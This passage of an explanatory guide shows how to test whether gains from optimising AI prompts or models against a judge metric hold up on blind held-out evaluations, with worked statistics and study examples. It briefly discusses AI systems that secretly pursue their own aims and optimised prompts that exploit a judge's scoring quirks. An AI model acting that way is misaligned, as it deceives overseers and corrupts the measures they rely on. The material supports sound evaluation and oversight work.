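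Fresh tests require a lot of work from outside researchers. *Protein target highlights in CASP15* reports that laboratories suggested 103 targets for the 2022 contest. The organisers released 98, then cancelled five of these because no structure was available in time for the assessment. The other 93 came from 48 research groups in 14 countries. These groups were studying the proteins anyway, so CASP got its answers far more cheaply than if it had commissioned the experiments.

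Even so, funding can run short. A forum post by boboviz (2025) relays a report by the news outlet STAT that Google DeepMind would give CASP one-time funding to support it for about 12 months. DeepMind developed AlphaFold, one of the systems that such contests evaluate. Independent assessors who do not know the competitors' identities are especially valuable when a developer helps pay for the test.

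Most AI teams have no such supply of answers. If Küpers needed a new blind set of 180 items for each release, the 600 items would last for three releases and leave 60 for development. Expert assessment is also expensive. Chen and colleagues paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, having one expert spend 15 minutes on each of 200 outputs would cost $7,500.

Reusing retired tests reduces the waste, because an old blind metric can still guide later searches. A team with several evaluations can also search with the ones that are easier to run and save the most trustworthy for the final check. However, a less reliable measure then guides the search, so more of the apparent gains may be false.

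### When no trusted metric exists

These precautions all assume that someone can build a trustworthy measure and then hide it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this is impossible for some of the research that AI agents may soon do. Their concern is tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

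Their main example is deciding whether a new AI system is safe to release. The direct test would be to deploy it where it could do serious harm and see what it does, but nobody can do that safely. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and probes of the model's internal activations, and must judge how well these predict behaviour after release. A hidden honesty test can show that a system has overfitted a visible one, but not whether either test predicts what the system will do when the stakes are high.

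Human assessment does not solve this problem. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice, so new reviewers with the same blind spots may approve the same flawed work. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make different mistakes from human researchers, and reviewers may not think to look for them.

Combining many studies raises the same problem as a panel of judges. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a system secretly pursues its own aims, and that ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about one in a thousand. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and they are worthless if it is wrong, the chance falls only to about 5%. The overall conclusion could therefore be badly overconfident even if each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

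This is an argument rather than an experiment, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. It applies only to alignment research questions for which any benchmark would itself depend on the uncertain judgement. It does not apply to the work of Chen and colleagues, who chose failures that public benchmarks already measure and so had benchmarks to hold back.

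Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying such questions through substitutes with known answers. One is a research problem that people solved after the agent's training data ended. Another is a task that experts can judge reliably but other people cannot, with the experts' verdicts kept as the gold score. Experiments on these substitutes could show which methods of supervision catch hidden errors, but researchers would still have to judge whether the same methods work on problems that no expert can check.

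## How to check a reported gain

A reader who finds a gain in a paper or an internal report can often estimate how much of it is real without repeating the search. The check takes six steps:

1. Find out what the optimiser saw, how many versions the judge scored and how the winner emerged.
2. Rebuild the winner with fresh random seeds.
3. Choose a blind metric, the number of items and the analysis before looking at any result.
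4. Run the old and new versions on the same items, once.
5. Report both gains with their intervals, and the retention.
6. If retention is low, test whether the blind metric measures the same property as the judge.

### Reconstructing the search

The search log is the best source for finding out which results guided decisions. Papers seldom include one, but the methods section usually shows this too. Phrases such as "early stopping", "best checkpoint" and "we selected" signal such decisions. If any of them were based on scores from a "held-out" set, that set was part of the scored set.

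The count of versions should include abandoned ones and any that people tried by hand. Together with the number of items, it gives a first estimate of how much luck could have added to the best score. For example, if 100 independent versions all have a true pass rate of 60%, the best score on 300 items will be about 7 points too high on average. Without a count, the check depends entirely on the later steps.

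### Rebuilding the winner

Rebuilding a trained model means training it again from the written recipe, while rebuilding a prompt means running it again with new sampling seeds. The old version needs the same number of fresh runs, because its original score may also have been too high or too low by chance.

A judge's results can vary widely between runs even when nothing has changed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, from August 2026, studies judges that look for missing facts in AI-written clinical notes. One unchanged judge, run three times on the same 131 pairs of notes, ordered 53%, 62% and 65% of the pairs correctly. The standard deviation is about 6 points, although three runs give only a rough estimate. With this much noise, five runs of each version leave a standard error of nearly 4 points on the difference between them. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 18 runs of each.

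Repeating the whole search shows whether the search method reliably finds improvements, while rebuilding the winning system shows only whether that system works.

### A worked case

Suppose a company has optimised the prompt of an assistant that answers customers' questions about their bills. A judge model passes or fails each answer against a rubric, and the assistant's pass rate has risen from 60% to 72%. To check this gain, the company has billing clerks decide whether each answer gives the right amount and the right next step, a measure it kept out of the optimisation. The assistant answers 400 new questions with both the original prompt and the optimised one, and the clerks assess the answers without knowing which prompt produced them.

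| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt passes | 206 | 34 |
| Old prompt fails | 50 | 110 |

The old prompt passes on 240 questions (60%) and the new one on 256 (64%), a gain of 4 points. On 316 questions the prompts get the same result, so the gain depends on the other 84. If the new version alone passes b of n pairs and the old version alone passes c, then

gain = (b − c) / n

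standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

Here the gain is 16/400, or 4 percentage points, and the standard error is (√83.36)/400, or 2.28 points. The 95% interval is 4 ± 1.96 × 2.28, or about −0.5 to 8.5 points.

The reported 12 points are far outside this interval, so the new prompt did not gain as much with the clerks as with the judge. The interval also includes zero, so the data do not establish any gain with the clerks. If the two prompts were equally good, 84 differing results would split at least this unevenly about 10% of the time.

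Using the same questions for both prompts makes the comparison much more precise. With a separate sample of 400 questions for each prompt, the standard error would be 3.4 points, and the company would need about 900 questions per prompt to match that precision.

The number of pairs that gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gain is roughly

n = 7.85 × (share of pairs with differing results) / gain².

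With 21% of pairs differing, detecting a 4-point gain takes about 1,030 pairs, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 4,100. The company should decide how small a gain it cares about before it starts testing. If it tests 400 pairs, gets an unclear result, adds another 630 and analyses all 1,030 together, its chance of declaring a gain that does not exist rises from 5% to about 9%. It could instead collect 1,030 fresh pairs and analyse them alone, or plan for two tests from the start and set a stricter threshold for each.

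The calculation also assumes the questions are independent. If the 400 questions came from 80 customers, five from each, and results for the same customer had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would widen to about −2 to 10 points.

### Retention and its interval

Retention here is 4/12, or 33%. Dividing the ends of the blind interval by 12 gives a range from −4% to 71%. This range treats the 12 points as fixed, which is right when measuring how much of the reported figure the clerks confirm.

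The judge's 12-point gain is uncertain too, which matters if the company wants to know how much of that gain carries over in general. The score that won the search is also biased upwards, so the company should first have the judge score the rebuilt versions on new questions. Suppose the gain is again 12 points, with a standard error of 3. If the two gains' errors are independent, Fieller's method, a standard way to get an interval for a ratio, gives a range of −4% to 92% for the share that carries over. When the judge's gain is less than about two standard errors from zero, the method gives no useful limits, and it is better to report the two gains without a ratio.

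Having the judge score the clerks' 400 questions also helps explain a loss. If the judge found a gain of 10 points on them, about 2 of the original 12 points would be due to luck. Another 6 would come from differences between the judge and the clerks, including the judge's scoring quirks. Each figure has a margin of error.

Retention also depends on the scale used to measure the gain. Suppose the clerks had passed 85% of the old prompt's answers and 89% of the new one's. In points, retention would still be 33%. Measured by the share of failures removed, it would be 89%, because the new prompt would have removed 27% of the failures the clerks saw and 30% of those the judge saw. Neither scale is always right, so the company should choose one in advance and publish all four pass rates.

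### Two prompts that failed a held-out test

The clinical-notes study shows what this kind of check can achieve. The researchers made pairs of notes that were identical except for one fact, which they removed from one note. A judge got a pair right if it scored the incomplete note lower, and a tie counted as half. They then used GEPA to improve two prompts, one for a fact checker that looks in the note for each fact on a list from the consultation, and one for a judge that reads the whole note and gives it a single score.

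The researchers split the data by consultation, because pairs from the same consultation share a transcript and a list of facts. GEPA learned from 45 consultations and used 20 others to accept or reject prompts. The researchers set aside another 47 before the search began and used them only at the end, once for each prompt.

| Prompt | Gain on 20 acceptance consultations | Gain on 47 held-out consultations | 95% interval for the held-out gain |
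|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checker | +5.2 points | −2.3 points | −7.4 to +2.7 |
| Whole-note judge | +7.3 points | +0.4 points | −12.6 to +13.3 |

The held-out result for the fact checker is informative because its interval excludes a gain of 5.2 points. The result for the whole-note judge is much weaker evidence. Its interval includes both zero and the 7.3-point gain from the acceptance set, so a real gain of that size remains possible.

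Neither gain was statistically significant, even on the acceptance set. The new fact checker did better than the old one on eight pairs there and worse on three, which would often happen by chance. However, a significant result would not have been much more reliable. At a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, the whole-note judge's detections rose from 1 to 12 of the 48 omissions on the acceptance set (p < 0.001) but fell from 17 to 11 of 131 on the held-out set. The p-value is misleading because GEPA had used the same 48 omissions to choose the prompt. A change of settings may also have contributed, since the search ran this judge once per note and the final test combined eight runs.

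The researchers had set rules for both prompts in advance. They would save a new prompt for the fact checker only if it beat the old one on held-out data, and it did not. For the whole-note judge, they would run the held-out test only if the new prompt beat the old one by more than 2 points on two measures in the acceptance set. It did, so they ran the test, which did not confirm the gain.

Reading the new prompts would not have revealed the problem. The fact checker's instructions grew from 564 to 3,183 characters, but they consisted of sensible clinical advice, such as preserving the difference between a suspected and a confirmed diagnosis.

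The study also shows that a negative result can depend on the settings. In an earlier search, the winning prompt told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check each one, but the judge had no reasoning budget. It ordered about 55% of the held-out pairs correctly, compared with 67% when it had a reasoning budget and the same prompt. A checker should therefore test the system with the settings people will use.

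Both sets of consultations had the same format and scoring, so the final test was a second split. This limitation matters less than it would if the measure were a judge's opinion, because the researchers knew which fact was missing from each note.

### Reading the result

When a system gains a lot on both the judge's scores and a blind evaluation, and the confidence interval for the blind gain excludes zero, at least part of the improvement is probably real. *When does an AI metric agree with humans?* describes such a case. An AI agent ran 50 experiments on training a small language model, guided by how often the model agreed with GPT-4 about which of two answers was better. A researcher then asked the agent what it had not tried, and the resulting recipe raised this agreement from 49.2% to 62.8%. In blind comparisons with the untrained model, people preferred the earlier recipe's answers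 52% of the time and the new recipe's answers 66% of the time. Each figure is based on about 150 ratings, so the 14-point rise has a margin of error of about 11 points.

The same study compared that recipe with a variant that scored 2 points higher on agreement with GPT-4. People preferred the variant to the untrained model only 60% of the time, 6 points less often than the original recipe, and the study treats this as a reversal. But that difference has the same 11-point margin of error, or a wider one if ratings of the same prompt are correlated. The human test was too imprecise to show whether the variant was better or worse.

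A result like this calls for more pairs or a more precise metric. It is not evidence against the gain, though people often read it that way because the estimate is close to zero. A blind result is evidence against a reported gain when its interval excludes that gain, as it did for the fact checker but not for the whole-note judge.

If the judge's scores show a large gain but the interval from the blind evaluation excludes most of it, the gain may have come from luck, scoring quirks or a real improvement that the blind metric does not measure. Chen and colleagues tested a version from the middle of the ranking as well as the winner, which can show whether the later part of the search achieved anything.

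### When the blind metric measures something else

To check whether the metric itself is causing low retention, a team can make an improvement it knows is real. The billing company could add the correct amount due for each customer to the old prompt, which should help by any sensible measure. If this raises the judge's pass rate by 20 points and the clerks' by 10, even a real gain may show a retention of only 50%, and the optimised prompt's 33% is less alarming. If the clerks' pass rate does not change, their test is probably a poor measure of this kind of improvement.

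The company can also have the judge and the clerks assess several old prompts that people wrote without seeing the judge's scores. If the judge and the clerks rank those prompts similarly but disagree about the optimised one, the optimised prompt probably exploits a quirk in the judge's scoring. If they also disagree about the old prompts, they may be measuring different things.

Reading individual disagreements is slower but more informative. In the clinical-notes study, a physician examined ten notes on which the best whole-note judge and a system that checks facts one by one had given opposite verdicts. The physician did not know which system had given which verdict, or whether anyone had removed a fact from the note, and agreed with the fact-by-fact system all ten times. If the two systems were equally reliable, a split this one-sided would happen about one time in 500. But the physician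 was one of the study's authors, so an outside expert would have been more convincing.

For the billing assistant, an expert could read a random sample of answers that the judge passed and the clerks failed. The judge was wrong to pass any answer that breaks the rubric. If an answer satisfies the rubric but confuses the customer, the clerks are using a different standard from the rubric, and the company has to decide which standard it wants.

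Results by category can show where a reported gain needs closer checking. In the study of the small language model, people preferred the lower-scoring model's answer in 60% of 40 comparisons on emotional tone but only 29% of 72 on personal advice. The true difference is probably smaller, because these are the highest and lowest rates among eight categories and the samples are small.

### When the rubric changed during the search

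The procedure so far assumes that the judge's rubric stayed the same. Some loops also rewrite the rubric, so it may have adapted to the systems it scores. Huang and colleagues faced this problem with a rubric for emotional-support conversations. Their loop chose and then wrote the qualities to be scored, partly based on how well those qualities separated models, and the study later compared many of the same models.

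One check is to rebuild the rubric without one developer's models and compare the new rankings with the original ones. When this leave-one-developer-out check excluded Anthropic's models, the rebuilt rubric ranked a group of Claude models in the same order except for one swap at the top, a rank correlation of 0.80. When it excluded OpenAI's models, the correlation was 1.00.

These correlations are weak evidence because they cover so few models. A single swap and a correlation of 0.80 imply a ranking of four models, and a random order would do at least that well one time in six. The perfect correlation covers only three models, and a random order would match it one time in six. All three were Claude models, so this result does not show how the rubric scores models from a developer whose models were not used to build it. The study's main finding was that one OpenAI model gave much more unwanted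 advice than its predecessor. A better test would check whether that difference still appears with a rubric built without OpenAI's models.

Excluding a developer's models also keeps the same judge. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks are not decisive and that people would need to score conversations with the same rubric.

Another option is to compare the rubric with criteria that were kept out of the optimisation loop. *DecoEvo* (2026) improves a problem solver and a rubric writer together. At the end, a separate fixed model matches the generated criteria with hidden gold ones. The match is scored with F1, which combines the share of generated criteria that match a gold one with the share of gold criteria that the rubric covers. DecoEvo's F1 was about 12 points higher than that of SkillOpt, an alternative method. When updates to the rubric writer depended on the solver's scores,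 F1 was 5 to 6 points lower than SkillOpt's, as one would expect if the rubric had dropped difficult criteria. The matching model agreed well with people on a sample of 150 pairs of criteria.

*SkillCoach* (2026) compares its first and final rubrics on 50 held-out cases from ten kinds of task, using a judge from outside the loop. The judge's rating of the rubric's usability rose from 81.5 to 94.3. This is weaker evidence than a match with hidden human criteria, because the rating is a language model's opinion of a rubric meant for a language model to apply.

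### What to disclose

Most published results lack the information these checks require. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for reporting evaluations, based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with practitioners. It also examines about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result.

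When several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. An apparent gain can therefore come only from differences in set-up if one organisation scored the old version and another scored the new one.

The framework covers five stages of an evaluation. The examples below apply it to the billing assistant, with invented details where the worked case has none.

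| Stage in *EVALUATION CARDS* | What the company should report |
|---|---|
| Design | The judge scores answers against a rubric; the clerks check the amount and the next step |
| Before execution | The optimiser saw scores and written reasons on 300 questions; the company fixed the clerks' test, its 400 new questions and its analysis before the search |
| Execution | The judge scored 100 versions; the highest average won; the company ran the old and new prompts five times each with the judge |
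| Lifecycle | The company has used the clerks' test once and will replace its questions after three uses |
| Reporting and publication | Judge: 60% to 72%. Clerks: 60% to 64%, gain −0.5 to 8.5 points. Retention: 33%, or −4% to 71% with the judge's gain fixed |

Reuel and colleagues include splits, contamination and gaming in the framework, but their online tool draws mainly on what organisations already publish. The tool does not cover commitments made before a run, which are kept in other records, such as preregistrations. For an optimised system, those records matter most, because you cannot tell from the final scores how many versions failed or how often someone consulted the blind metric.

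The company also has to report any earlier prompts that failed the clerks' test. Before the search, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the file of questions, and it can keep the questions private while they are in use. When it retires the test and releases the questions, anyone can confirm that they match the hash.
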